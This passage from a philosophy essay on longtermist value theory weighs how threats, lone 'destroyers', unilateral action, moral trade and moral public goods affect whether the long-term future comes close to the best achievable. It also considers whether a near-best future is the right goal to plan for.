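It isn't clear what it means for happiness and suffering to be "equally intense." In Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, an imagined dialogue, one speaker defends symmetry with a simple learning program whose rewards run from 0 to 1. If 0.5 is the neutral point, a pleasure 0.2 above it offsets a pain 0.2 below it. The other speaker replies that the choice of neutral point is arbitrary. If it is 0.5, the worst state is as bad as the best is good, but if it is 0.99, the worst state is 99 times as bad as the best is good.

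λ compares harm with the *best* use of the same resources. If a few extraordinary experiences are far better than all the others, ordinary misery weighs little. Suppose ordinary happy lives achieve 1 per cent of the best possible value, and miserable lives are as bad as happy ones are good. Then λ is only 0.01, and misuse is barely worse than waste. To raise λ even to 1, somebody would have to produce suffering as efficiently as an ideal civilization produces bliss, which nobody is likely to do by accident. So if happiness and suffering have equal moral weight, the fat tail that makes a view fussy also makes accidental harm less important, though it doesn't protect against someone who deliberately tries to make the worst thing she can.

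### Threats

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a threat as a commitment to make the world worse by someone else's standards unless that person makes concessions. Both sides of an ordinary trade can agree that it makes the world no worse, but the target of a threat will probably wish the threatener had never existed, whether or not she gives in. For the same resources, a threatener also tends to get more leverage from a specific harm than from withholding an equivalent good. Threateners therefore have a reason to look for a high λ, and the threats they carry out could have an unusually high one.

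Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Agents with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and they could lose most of their resources by giving in to threats. If they start with 60 per cent of all resources and concede half of that, and everyone else achieves nothing, the score falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

Existing laws forbid many kinds of threat, and most legal systems recognize that people can sign contracts under duress. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that no legal system excludes every threat that destroys value, and they suspect that it is hard to draw that line objectively. They also doubt that groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably excluded such threats. They admit that they haven't studied threats closely, and say that researchers publish little on the subject because publicity could make threats more likely.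 So they offer an argument about incentives, but no estimate of how often people would carry out threats.

They conclude that preventing threats is worth a lot of effort and resources, though how much depends on λ. If executed threats would otherwise take up 0.5 per cent of resources, preventing them is worth up to half of all resources at λ = 99, but only up to 1 per cent at λ = 1.

### Counting goods and bads together or apart

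If value has a low ceiling, people can waste most of civilization's resources without losing much. Whether they can also do harm without losing much depends on what the ceiling applies to. A view counts goods and bads *jointly* if it subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the ceiling to the balance. It counts them *separately* if it applies the ceiling to the goods alone and subtracts the bads afterwards. (On a linear view, which has no ceiling, the two methods give the same result.)

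Suppose that using 0.1 per cent of resources well is enough to reach the ceiling, that people misuse 1 per cent and use the rest well, and that λ is 1. If the view counts goods and bads jointly, the balance is 0.98 of what all the resources could have produced. This is 980 times what is needed to reach the ceiling, so the future scores 1. If the view counts them separately, the goods still score 1, but the bads are ten times the size of the ceiling. With no limit on bads, they subtract 10 and the future scores −9. If bads have a limit equal to the ceiling on goods, they subtract only 1 and the future scores 0.

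If goods and bads are counted separately and bads have no limit, a near-best future in this example can misuse only 0.01 per cent of its resources, compared with 5 per cent on a linear view with the same λ. If one solar system like MacAskill's Common-sense Eutopia were enough to reach the ceiling, one solar system as bad as that one is good, anywhere among 10^22 stars, would cancel it. Once civilization had reached the ceiling, settling more stars would add no value but would create more places where something could go wrong.

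On such a view, atrocities committed before anyone gets to plan the future could also limit how good it can be, because later goods can't fully compensate for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this intellectually interesting but probably of little practical importance.

They use these distinctions to sort views by how likely a mostly-great future is on each one. They assume that groups with different values can trade, and that carrying out threats uses up a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

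| Ceiling on value? | How the view treats bads | Prospects for a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Jointly with goods, not very heavily | Likely |
| Yes | Jointly with goods, heavily | Unlikely |
| Yes | Separately, with a limit at least as large as the ceiling on goods | Unlikely; net value is zero at best |
| Yes | Separately, with no limit or a much larger one | Unlikely; net value is probably negative |
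| No | Not very heavily | Uncertain |
| No | Heavily | Unlikely |

If people can prevent these threats, MacAskill and Moorhouse think that only linear views still miss a mostly-great future.

The second row seems too pessimistic unless threats use up quite a lot of resources. Suppose again that 0.1 per cent of resources is enough to reach the ceiling, but that λ is 99. If people misuse 0.9 per cent of resources, the balance is still 0.1, or 10 per cent, a hundred times what it takes to reach the ceiling. The score stays at 1 until misuse reaches 0.999 per cent, then falls to zero at 1 per cent, so there is hardly any warning before all the value is lost. Even so, the ceiling allows almost ten times as much misuse as a linear view allows in a near-best future.

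### One act that destroys everything

In all these cases, the harm someone does is proportional to the resources she misuses. That would change if a single act could destroy value everywhere. *Civilizational vulnerabilities* quotes Nick Bostrom's term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who might commit such an act. They would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

If a fraction d of agents are both willing and able to ruin the outcome, and there are N agents acting independently, the chance that at least one of them ruins it is 1 − (1 − d)^N. With a million agents and a rate of one in a million, the chance is about 63 per cent. As under the weakest-link rule, 999,999 harmless agents can't make up for one harmful agent, although being harmless is much easier than being right.

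Forethought's piece on moral diversity uses this idea in a model of how many people should share power. In the model, a single "destroyer" among the powerholders leaves the future with no value. When only a few people hold power, adding another is worthwhile because she might be one of the rare people whose values would make the future go very well. Once the group probably includes such a person, adding more people mainly raises the risk of including a destroyer. The piece's "wild guess" is that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, with every order of magnitude in that range equally likely. On that guess, adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000 of them and does harm after that.

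The same guess implies that the chance of at least one destroyer is about 9 per cent among 10,000 powerholders, 56 per cent among a million, and 98 per cent among 100 million. But the author thinks it somewhat unlikely that one actor could destroy so much, and gives this model less weight than the models of the benefits of diversity. Perhaps most plausibly, a destroyer would act secretly in a distant part of space. Other powerholders would very likely foresee this, and could demand verifiable commitments from anyone who wanted to leave the solar system.

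Physicists have studied one possible act of this kind, triggering vacuum decay. A region of space would fall into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 20 physicists. On average, they gave a 45.6 per cent chance that vacuum decay is physically possible and, if it is, an 18.8 per cent chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could cause it. Few answers were near the second average, as 11 physicists answered zero and five gave 90 per cent or more.

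*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that a galactic civilization could destroy the universe at around 25 per cent, and the chance for one with only a solar system's resources very low. If that is right, N is the number of agents with resources on a galactic scale, which excludes most people. The essay also estimates that most, but not all, of the value within reach would be lost.

Small risks add up if agents can ruin the outcome in any year. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos 2017) models a civilization in which E parties each have a probability P of ending it in a given year. Its chance of surviving for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and its median lifetime is about 0.7/(EP) years. For a civilization with a million such parties to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting five billion years, as Common-sense Eutopia does, each party can have only about a two in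 10^17 chance per year of ending it. That requires far more reliability than we could expect from good character alone.

But this assumes the risk stays constant. If the total annual risk halves every century, it can start as high as 0.05 per cent and still leave a 90 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. So an early period of high risk need not be fatal if people keep reducing it.

### When everyone means well

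A disaster can happen even if nobody wants one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of agents who care only about the common good. Any of them can take some step, such as publishing dangerous research, without the others' agreement, and each will do so if she estimates that its value is positive. A harmful step therefore goes ahead if even one of them overestimates its value enough to think it positive.

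In Bostrom and colleagues' model of the unilateralist's curse, agents' errors in estimating the value of a step follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single agent will wrongly take the step about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent takes it is about 50 per cent with four agents and 58 per cent with five. A majority vote among the same five would go wrong only about 3 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. A larger group's average estimate tends to be closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to be further away, and the highest estimate determines whether the step is taken when any agent can act alone.

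The curse is strongest for steps that are only moderately harmful. If a step's true value is −6, only about one agent in a billion will think it positive, and a group of a million has a 0.1 per cent chance of including one. So ordinary errors of judgment would rarely lead anyone to destroy everything. But moral errors may not follow a bell curve. Someone convinced that existence contains far more suffering than happiness might see its end as an improvement, and her estimate would differ from everyone else's by more than slight random error.

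The curse also arises when any one agent can prevent something good. Bostrom and colleagues retell the Norse myth in which the dead god Baldr may return if everything weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. A civilization that needed unanimous consent for its best future would face the same problem.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that agents in this position become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They could share what they know, act only when they estimate the action's value to be unusually high, or defer to the law or a majority vote. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias. A person who defers doesn't have to change her mind about what would be best.

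*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without permission have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favor their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most others with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. The objection is strong for leaks, inventions and new moral ideas, but weak for acts that could destroy civilization, because nobody would be left to record the ones that went badly.

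### Can institutions do it more cheaply?

Making everyone trustworthy is only one way to reduce the risk from destroyers. In the earlier example, a million agents with a one-in-a-million rate of destroyers had a 63 per cent chance of disaster. If monitors stop 99 per cent of attempts, that chance falls to about 1 per cent. Improving people's values would achieve the same only if it cut the rate of destroyers to one in 100 million.

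*Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* considers several institutions that could stop a few agents from destroying everything. If a catastrophe requires huge amounts of energy, a law could limit how many resources any one civilization may own, and an enforcer with more than the limit could uphold it. Many civilizations could instead agree to act together against anyone who exceeds the limit, or every settlement could contain a monitoring system that looks only for attempts at mass destruction. For any of these methods, people need to agree only that nobody should do things that might destroy everything, even if they still disagree about what makes a future good.

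The enforcer might need few resources. If it used 1 per cent of all resources and produced nothing of value, the loss on a linear view would be 1 per cent. The greater danger is that it could become corrupt, drift from its original values, or cause the catastrophe itself. Another worry in the essay is that an enforcer which monitors communications and can eliminate over-expanding civilizations is hard to reconcile with freedom. Relying on many civilizations to enforce the limit avoids this concentration of power, but a few of them could then decide to ignore the limit and combine their resources.

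Institutions can also prevent the smaller harms that add up to b, as long as people recognize them as harms. Most people, even those with very different ideals, could agree to outlaw torture. It is much harder to outlaw the mistreatment of digital servants if most people, including the police and judges, don't believe the servants can suffer. Preventing harms like these still requires moral accuracy, because enough people would have to understand the harm to get a law passed, though this might be a majority rather than nearly everyone.

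### Rules that bind everyone

MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that a majority might ban goods that it doesn't particularly value but that a minority values highly. They compare this to the criminalization of MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. These drugs are arguably not very harmful to society, and Forethought's shorter summary suggests that from a hedonist's perspective they may be the best goods you can buy.

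Such a ban can reduce the future's value more than the majority's own mistakes would have. If it limits everyone to 0.3 of the best possible value, the future can reach at most 0.3. Without the ban, a minority with correct values and 49 per cent of the resources could have achieved 0.49 by itself.

Bans of this kind are especially harmful on a fussy view. If a few strange experiences are far better than all the others, most people may well find them pointless or repellent. On an easygoing view, a ban matters less because people can achieve nearly as much value in other ways. If a decent life is 95 per cent as good as the best one, a law that prohibits the best lives reduces the value achieved by at most 5 per cent.

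A ban that is too broad could still be worth having if it also prevents terrible things. Suppose people would otherwise misuse 1 per cent of resources and use the rest perfectly, and a broad ban would stop all the misuse but hold everyone to 0.3. At λ = 99, the ban would raise the future's score from 0 to 0.3, which is a great improvement. At λ = 1, it would lower the score from 0.98 to 0.3, which is a huge loss.

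A constitution could require more than a simple majority, such as two-thirds, for any ban. Then 60 per cent of voters couldn't outlaw something just because they disliked it. But if more than a third of voters profited from digital servants, they could block a law to protect the servants, who might not have a vote. Allowing simple majorities to ban only what seriously harms someone would be better in principle, but people would still have to agree on who can be harmed.

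## Whether a correct minority can secure most of the value by trade

People who want digital servants treated well may be too few to pass a law, but they can offer the majority something in return for treating the servants well. If most people care little about the servants and decent treatment costs little, a small payment might be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a mostly-great future is possible even on a demanding view of value, mainly because of bargains like this.

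If each person's resources serve only their own values, as assumed in the calculations so far, people with the right values need about half of all resources for a mostly-great future. With trade, they could end up directing far more resources than they started with, or other people's resources could serve their values too.

### Trading over moral differences

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat if she gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Both are then vegetarians, although still only Victoria believes that animals matter.

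Trade can work even between people who are directly opposed on an issue. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, their donations would roughly cancel out. Both would prefer that the money go to Oxfam, so they can agree to give it there instead.

Compromise can also be better than a fight for control. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If each side has an even chance of winning everything, each can expect 50 per cent of what it wants. If they instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists would miss least, each side might get about 60 per cent of what it wants, with no risk.

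MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same idea to the whole universe. If most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, a small group of total utilitarians could have all the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups might also trade because they differ in how soon they want resources, how much risk they accept, or which star systems they find beautiful.

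### When few people want distant galaxies

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* presents a simple model of this kind of bargain. A few people hold the correct view, which is linear in resources, and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing lives. A few others are *rivals*, whose preferences are also linear in resources but conflict with the correct view. They might want to keep space untouched, or to fill it with copies of themselves. Everyone else is easily satisfied and cares little about what happens far away.

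In the model, an auction allocates the resources of space. The easily satisfied majority bids up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies. More distant galaxies stay cheap, and the people with correct views and their rivals divide them. If both groups have the same resources per person on average, the future scores

V = B / (B + R),

where B is the number of people with correct views and R is the number of rivals. The formula ignores whatever the majority keeps, which is reasonable because the Milky Way has only a few hundred billion of the 10^22 stars within reach.

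Suppose one person in 10,000 has the correct view and one in 10,000 is a rival. With trade, the future achieves half of its possible value. Without trade, it would achieve only 0.0001 of that value, assuming everyone else achieves nothing. The table shows how the fraction achieved with trade changes with the number of rivals.

| Rivals in the population | Score if 1 person in 10,000 is right |
|---|---|
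| 1 in 100,000 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.001 |

The size of the indifferent majority makes no difference. People with correct views must outnumber their rivals for a mostly-great future, and by at least nine to one for a near-best one. The thresholds are the same under simple addition when mistaken holders achieve nothing, but here they apply only to people who want distant galaxies. Wealth matters too. If rivals are as common as people with correct views but ten times as rich, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.09.

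Trade could also work without an auction. Suppose everyone starts with an equal claim on every galaxy. People with correct views could swap their claims on the Milky Way for the majority's claims on distant galaxies. The majority would get slightly more of what it wants and give up nothing it cares about.

The model also supports spreading power widely. With both rates at one in 10,000, the expected score under a single ruler picked at random is 0.0001, because she almost certainly has no interest in distant galaxies. The expected score rises to about 0.09 with a thousand randomly chosen powerholders, 0.43 with ten thousand, and practically 0.5 with a hundred thousand. Beyond that, adding people makes the outcome more predictable but no better on average.

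Without trade, the expected score would be 0.0001 however many people shared power. A commenter on Forethought's shorter summary explained the difference, and MacAskill agreed. Concentrating power makes the share held by people with correct views more variable without changing its expected size. This variability lowers the expected value of the future if trade makes having 10 per cent of power in the right hands less than ten times as good as having 1 per cent.

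### How many rivals to expect

*The value of moral diversity* says it is plausible that rivals are about as rare as people with correct views, because both groups have to want vast resources and care about distant places, which few people do today. But the paper accepts that a small, committed minority achieves little if more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a rough guess that comes close to this bad case. They suggest that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. This implies that about one person in ten has roughly linear preferences of some kind.

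On that guess, if one person in 10,000 has the correct view, the future scores only 0.001. A mostly-great future requires more than 5 per cent of people to be right, and a near-best one requires 9 per cent. Trade lowers both thresholds tenfold, but a tiny minority still secures almost none of the value. The guess also concerns altruists in general, and many of them could be mistaken about what is best.

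Linear preferences are rare now, but MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons why they might spread. Long reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might lead more people to adopt them. Wealth could too, because once people have satisfied their other wants, they will spend what is left on whichever want levels off most slowly, whether or not it is altruistic.

This is a serious problem for the model. A person counts as easily satisfied only if she has no use for another galaxy. If she would like one even slightly, and has already bought everything she prefers to it, she will bid for it against the people with correct views. So if most people had a faint preference for statues of themselves, they would behave like rivals.

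The timing of the bargain may matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people who aren't yet rich could get most of what they want from goods whose value levels off quickly, and might let others have the rest. Once they are very rich, they will want more of the remaining resources. People today also don't know what they would value after long reflection, so they might now accept a fair procedure that they would reject later. An early agreement could therefore succeed even if far fewer people were morally right, provided it left them room to discover what is best.

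### Satisfying two views with the same resources

Two views are *resource-compatible* if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of hedonists, who want bliss, and people who mainly value wisdom. The two groups might agree to create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise. Such a society is a *hybrid good*, and if it is possible, neither group has to give up much.

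Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that when two parties have linear preferences and equal resources, a hybrid good can at most double the value each achieves. If each party uses its own half of the resources, it achieves half the value it would get from using them all, and a perfect hybrid raises this to the full amount. For a hundred equal parties to gain a hundredfold, they would need a single good that was nearly ideal for all of them, which is unlikely to exist.

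However, a small minority could gain much more than twofold by trading with a large majority. Suppose people with correct views hold 1 per cent of resources. The majority could change how it uses its galaxies in a way that reduces their value to the majority by 0.5 per cent and achieves 60 per cent of the best possible value on the correct view. In return for making this change everywhere, the majority receives the minority's 1 per cent. The majority then gets 99.5 per cent of the best possible value on its own view, instead of 99 per cent, and the future's score rises from 0.01 to 0.6.

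This works because the majority loses less from the change than the minority can give in return. A minority with 0.01 per cent of resources could secure only changes that lose the majority less than 0.01 per cent of its value. The trade must also create a lot of value, by the standards of the correct view, in galaxies that people designed mainly for some other purpose. If that view is fussy, it probably wouldn't. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people with different linear views can gain much by trading with each other. If each view has a very particular ideal, a compromise will usually be far from both.

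People with similar views may even gain less from trading with each other than with people whose views are very different. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, and nobody can worship both at once. Claudia cares mostly about the environment, so Annie and Bob would each probably gain more by trading with her than with each other. The utilitarian factions that want slightly different kinds of hedonium are in the same position as Annie and Bob. People who are nearly right could therefore be among the worst trading partners for people who are exactly right.

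If value grows faster than the resources devoted to it, dividing resources is especially wasteful. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain is proportional to the square of its size. Half of all matter would give her only a quarter of the possible value, so she would prefer an even chance of getting everything. She could agree to a lottery instead of fighting, which Ord suggests for cases where no fixed division satisfies both sides. If she had 1 per cent of resources, she could exchange a guaranteed 0.0001 of the possible value for a 1 per cent chance of all of it. This would make her expected value a hundred times higher, but she would have a 99 per cent chance of getting nothing.

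### Goods that everyone values a little

Trade might produce a great future even if nobody makes the good their priority. A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. In *Moral public goods*, Paul Christiano, who named the idea, described a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble would like all the nobles to give to the peasants, but none of them cares enough to give alone.

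Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill hers with copies of herself or with something that everybody values, such as civilizations of happy people. She values a galaxy of her own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and places no value on other people's copies. Without an agreement, everyone makes copies of themselves. If they all agree to produce the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much, so by her own standards she is a thousand times better off.

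The general condition is simple. Suppose each person's utility is

u = x + my,

where x is what she spends on her own good, y is what everyone together spends on the shared good, and m is how much she values the shared good relative to her own. If N people each move one unit of spending to the shared good, each loses 1 and gains mN. The agreement is worthwhile if mN is at least 1, or

N ≥ 1/m.

In the example, m is 0.001, so a thousand people would break even and a million would gain a thousandfold. *The value of moral diversity* guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, with every order of magnitude equally likely. On that guess, a thousand people have an even chance of being enough, and a million people are always enough.

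If the shared good is also the best use of resources, this future scores 1, even though everyone in it cares far more about copies of herself. In the auction model, the same million people would all be rivals and the future would score 0. But many people still have to care at least slightly about the shared good. If 600,000 of the million value it and the others value only their own copies, the 600,000 can gain six hundredfold by cooperating, but the future scores 0.6. A near-best future requires 900,000 to take part.

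### Why people might not pay

Each person would do even better if everyone else contributed and she didn't. If her own galaxy of copies is worth 1 to her, she gets 1,000 by contributing along with everyone else and almost 1,001 if she alone keeps her galaxy. Everyone has the same incentive to free-ride, so the agreement may collapse even though they would all be far better off with it.

A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs prevents free-riding, but one stubborn or confused person can stop the whole project. Lowering the threshold to 90 per cent brings back the incentive to let others pay. An appendix to Forethought's piece works through such a case, with 1,000 people who value the shared good 1 per cent as much as their own. If the contract takes effect, each signer pays $1 for something worth at least $9 to her. Yet in the equilibrium the appendix calculates, each person signs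 with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract has only a 33 per cent chance of taking effect.

Larger gains make the contract more likely to succeed, but they may have to be enormous. If 100 million people value the shared good 0.1 per cent as much as their own, the contract succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If they value it 0.001 per cent as much, it succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, even though each signer would still get $900 of value for her dollar. Someone who expects such a contract might change her values so that she no longer cares about the shared good and nobody asks her to pay.

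Governments solve this problem by collecting taxes. Christiano thinks libertarians are wrong to treat private charity as an adequate substitute, because each noble's willingness to pay depends on the others having to pay too. Forethought likewise favours distributing power widely under a government that can tax people for goods they vote for. Such a government can also tax people who don't value the shared good, which would raise the score above 0.6 in the earlier example. But this is no longer a trade that benefits everyone, and it gives whoever controls the government a lot of power over what gets built.

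A more speculative solution is *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. If the universe is big enough, it may contain many distant agents who make decisions much as you do. Whether you fund a shared good is then evidence of whether they will. This removes the incentive to free-ride, even for a single ruler who holds all the power on Earth. The solution depends on the contested view that you should choose acts partly for what they indicate about others' choices, not only for what they cause. Forethought's writers disagree about how large the gains would be.

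Cooperation doesn't help with every kind of preference. Some people may give a fixed fraction of their resources to shared goods, however much those goods achieve. This fits how people behave now, since they rarely give a larger share of their income after learning that some charities are far more effective than they thought. If everyone gives 5 per cent and spends the rest on things of no value, the future scores at most 0.05, whatever agreements they make.

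With some preferences, spreading power reduces spending on a shared good. Suppose there are 10,000 units of resources, and each person wants one unit for herself before spending anything on the shared good. A single ruler would spend 9,999 units on it, while a thousand people would spend only 9,000. This happens if each person cares so little about the shared good that she wouldn't give up her own unit even for a thousandfold gain. Forethought found that in most of the cases it examined, wide distribution helped if people could coordinate. Without coordination, it sometimes reduced spending on the shared good, because one ruler's private wants take fewer resources to satisfy than a whole population's.

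### Whether the shared good is the right one

Funding a shared good makes the future great only if that good is close to the best use of resources. People might agree to fill space with happy humanlike minds even though other minds could have much better lives with the same resources. If the correct view is fussy and the shared good achieves only 1 per cent of the best possible value, the future scores 0.01 even if everyone contributes everything they have.

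Coordination could even make things worse than leaving people alone. Forethought mentions that people might jointly fund excessive punishment for wrongdoers, which would have negative value, or vast nature reserves, which might have none. In the auction model, a minority of one in 10,000 could secure half of all value if its rivals were equally few. But a tax that diverted every galaxy to a popular but mediocre good would prevent this.

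People also won't necessarily choose the good with the broadest appeal. Suppose a nationalist values benefits to her nation 100 times as much as a good that all of humanity shares. She can cooperate with a billion fellow nationalists or with ten billion people in total. The larger group has only ten times as many contributors, which doesn't make up for how much less she values its project, so she joins the nationalists.

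The outlook is better if moral realism is true and many people care at least a little about promoting whatever is in fact best (the good *de dicto*). They could then agree to fund the best use of resources before they know what it is, and pay for the research to find out. Even if each person cared only slightly about being right, their combined contributions could fund enough research to reach a very accurate answer. If there are no moral facts, people who all say they want "the best" may each mean something different, and so may not share a goal.

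Ord acknowledges that moral trade could make the world worse on the correct view, but thinks this unlikely because people's moral views probably cluster around the truth. That is a good reason to expect trade to improve the world. But on a fussy view, trades among people whose views are only near the truth could improve the world enormously and still leave it far from the best feasible future.

### What a trade depends on

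Trade requires people to keep their promises. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, which Ord calls *factual trust*. Regular checks can help, or each of them could deposit money that they would lose by cheating. She also needs *counterfactual trust*, which is confidence that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. This is harder to secure, because Paul himself may not know what he would have done. Someone might even start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. Similarly, an easily satisfied person could pretend to want distant galaxies in order to get more in exchange for them.

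MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make many deals easier, by finding them with little effort and making contracts that nobody can break. Binding commitments could also make threats more credible. They mostly imagine people bargaining before they settle space widely, over claims to resources that nobody has reached yet. Tomasik also thinks bargaining would be easiest then, because distance would make later agreements harder to negotiate and check. A message from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, would take about 55 million years to reach the centre. Inspectors could travel to distant galaxies to check compliance, but the inhabitants might destroy them.

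One solution would be to send a mix of factions to every galaxy, so that the factions could watch each other. Another would be for the factions to agree on a single plan and send it everywhere. Tomasik warns, however, that minds that keep learning for billions of years may not keep their original goals. The founders' successors might then not honor a contract the founders had made.

The people with correct views also need something to trade with. Tomasik points out that compromises reflect power rather than fairness, so a group that could never win a fight can't expect much in a bargain. If people with correct views have no secure claim to any resources, the majority has no reason to trade for what it could take. People with correct views may also be absent from the bargaining. If one person in a million has the correct view, a randomly chosen group of 10,000 powerholders would have about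 a 1 per cent chance of including anyone who does.

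## Whether near-best is the right standard, and how to plan when unsure

If people with correct views are few, and may be absent when others bargain over the future, a near-best future can seem like the wrong goal. A commenter put this objection to Moorhouse in the 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. The commenter granted that only a narrow range of futures is near-best, but preferred to picture society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, not as an expedition to an island. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will converge on the right values, and they worry about threats. So society will probably miss a near-best future whether it aims for one or just keeps improving things, but steady improvement will at least make life better.

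### Climbing the nearest hill

The commenter cited Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, which raises a similar problem about justice. When institutions interact, changing one can make the others work better or worse. Gaus (2018), in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, argues that a society in this position will almost certainly face what he calls The Choice, between local improvements in justice and the pursuit of ideal justice. Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal*, sums up Gaus's advice by saying that you should probably climb whichever mountain you are on, because you probably can't see the highest one from there.

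Suppose a society scores 0.3 and is considering two reforms. Unbreakable contracts alone would lower the score to 0.2, because they make threats more credible. A ban on threats alone would lower it to 0.29, because enforcement is expensive and there is little trade to protect. Both reforms together would raise it to 0.8. A society that makes one change at a time, and only if it raises the score, will stay at 0.3. The Niskanen Center's *Political Idealism Leads Us Astray* describes this danger as being stranded at a "local optimum", though it reports that Gaus still thinks pursuing improvements is the better rule.

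A fussy view doesn't have to create this problem. In the product model, raising any factor raises the total value, as long as no other factor is zero. The best future is then a narrow peak, but the only one, so people who keep making improvements are also heading towards it. The commenter's two strategies lead in different directions only if there are several peaks, and it's an open question how far that is true of the long-run future.

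Even if there are several peaks and people will probably miss the highest one, aiming for it could still be the better choice. Suppose steady improvement is certain to reach 0.01, while an all-out attempt at the best feasible future either succeeds or leaves nothing of value. The attempt has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above 1 per cent, so a 5 per cent chance would be enough, even though the attempt would probably fail.

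Moorhouse replied that the worry could mean two things. The first is that maximizing the chance of passing some threshold may do badly in expected value. For example, a 10 per cent chance of a future at 0.51, and otherwise nothing, gives a better chance of a mostly-great future than a certain 0.4, but only about an eighth of the expected value. Moorhouse found this worry fairly plausible, and his own example was a plan to centralize power and hope that the ruler decides well. The second is that expected value itself might favor a long shot that seems fanatical. He was sympathetic to this too, and said that the plan with the highest expected value may not be the right one to follow. He hoped the two approaches would recommend similar things in practice, since concentrated power looks bad under both.

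His earlier point that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could still be vastly better than today only partly answers the objection. It explains why a low score isn't a reason for despair, and it implies that people who improve the ship but never reach the island may have achieved something wonderful. But it doesn't show that they were right to stop there. If a future at 0.00001 is wonderful, then on a linear view the best one is 100,000 times as valuable. Someone who thinks the first future is good enough, and that going further would add very little, has in effect adopted an easygoing view, on which that future is already near-best.

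The objection is much stronger against treating 0.9 as a pass mark. When value adds up, there is no tipping point, so raising the share of resources held by people with correct values from 1 to 5 per cent is worth as much as raising it from 91 to 95. A near-best future may require nearly everyone to be right, but having a few more people right is worthwhile even when far fewer are.

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against Nick Bostrom's proposal that people who care about the long term should focus only on reducing existential risk. They say this focus would make sense if likely futures were all either extremely good or comparatively worthless, but they also reject that view. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* defends a weaker claim, that most ways of locking in a departure from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10 per cent of the value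 we could otherwise have had. If so, aiming for the nearest good outcome is safe only if people can still leave it for a better one.

MacAskill proposes a middle course in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks past utopias should make us wary of designing an ideal society, but that solving the most urgent problems one by one, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For example, a list of urgent problems won't help people decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom. He suggests securing things that are useful for almost any goal, such as scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe and the ability to trade, while keeping many futures possible.

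The commenter similarly favored changing institutions, technologies and even human moral psychology so that society moves towards better regions. It is hard to tell whether a society is on track when nobody knows the destination. Some goods on MacAskill's list, such as technological capability, also make it easier for mistaken people to lock in their mistakes.

### When the correct view might be easygoing

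Suppose a planner gives equal credence to two views of value. On the linear view, value rises in proportion to the resources people use well. On the easygoing view, value reaches its maximum once people use 0.1 per cent of resources well, whatever happens to the rest. Resources devoted to one view's ideal are worth nothing on the other. The planner can devote everything to either ideal, or give 99.9 per cent to the linear ideal and 0.1 per cent to the easygoing one.

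Someone unsure whether the linear or the easygoing view is right could score each future as a fraction of the best feasible one on each view, then average the two fractions. Or she could compare the absolute amounts of value at stake, which requires a common unit. Suppose the two views agree about how much good the first 0.1 per cent of resources can do, and call that amount 1. The best future is then worth 1,000 on the linear view and 1 on the easygoing view.

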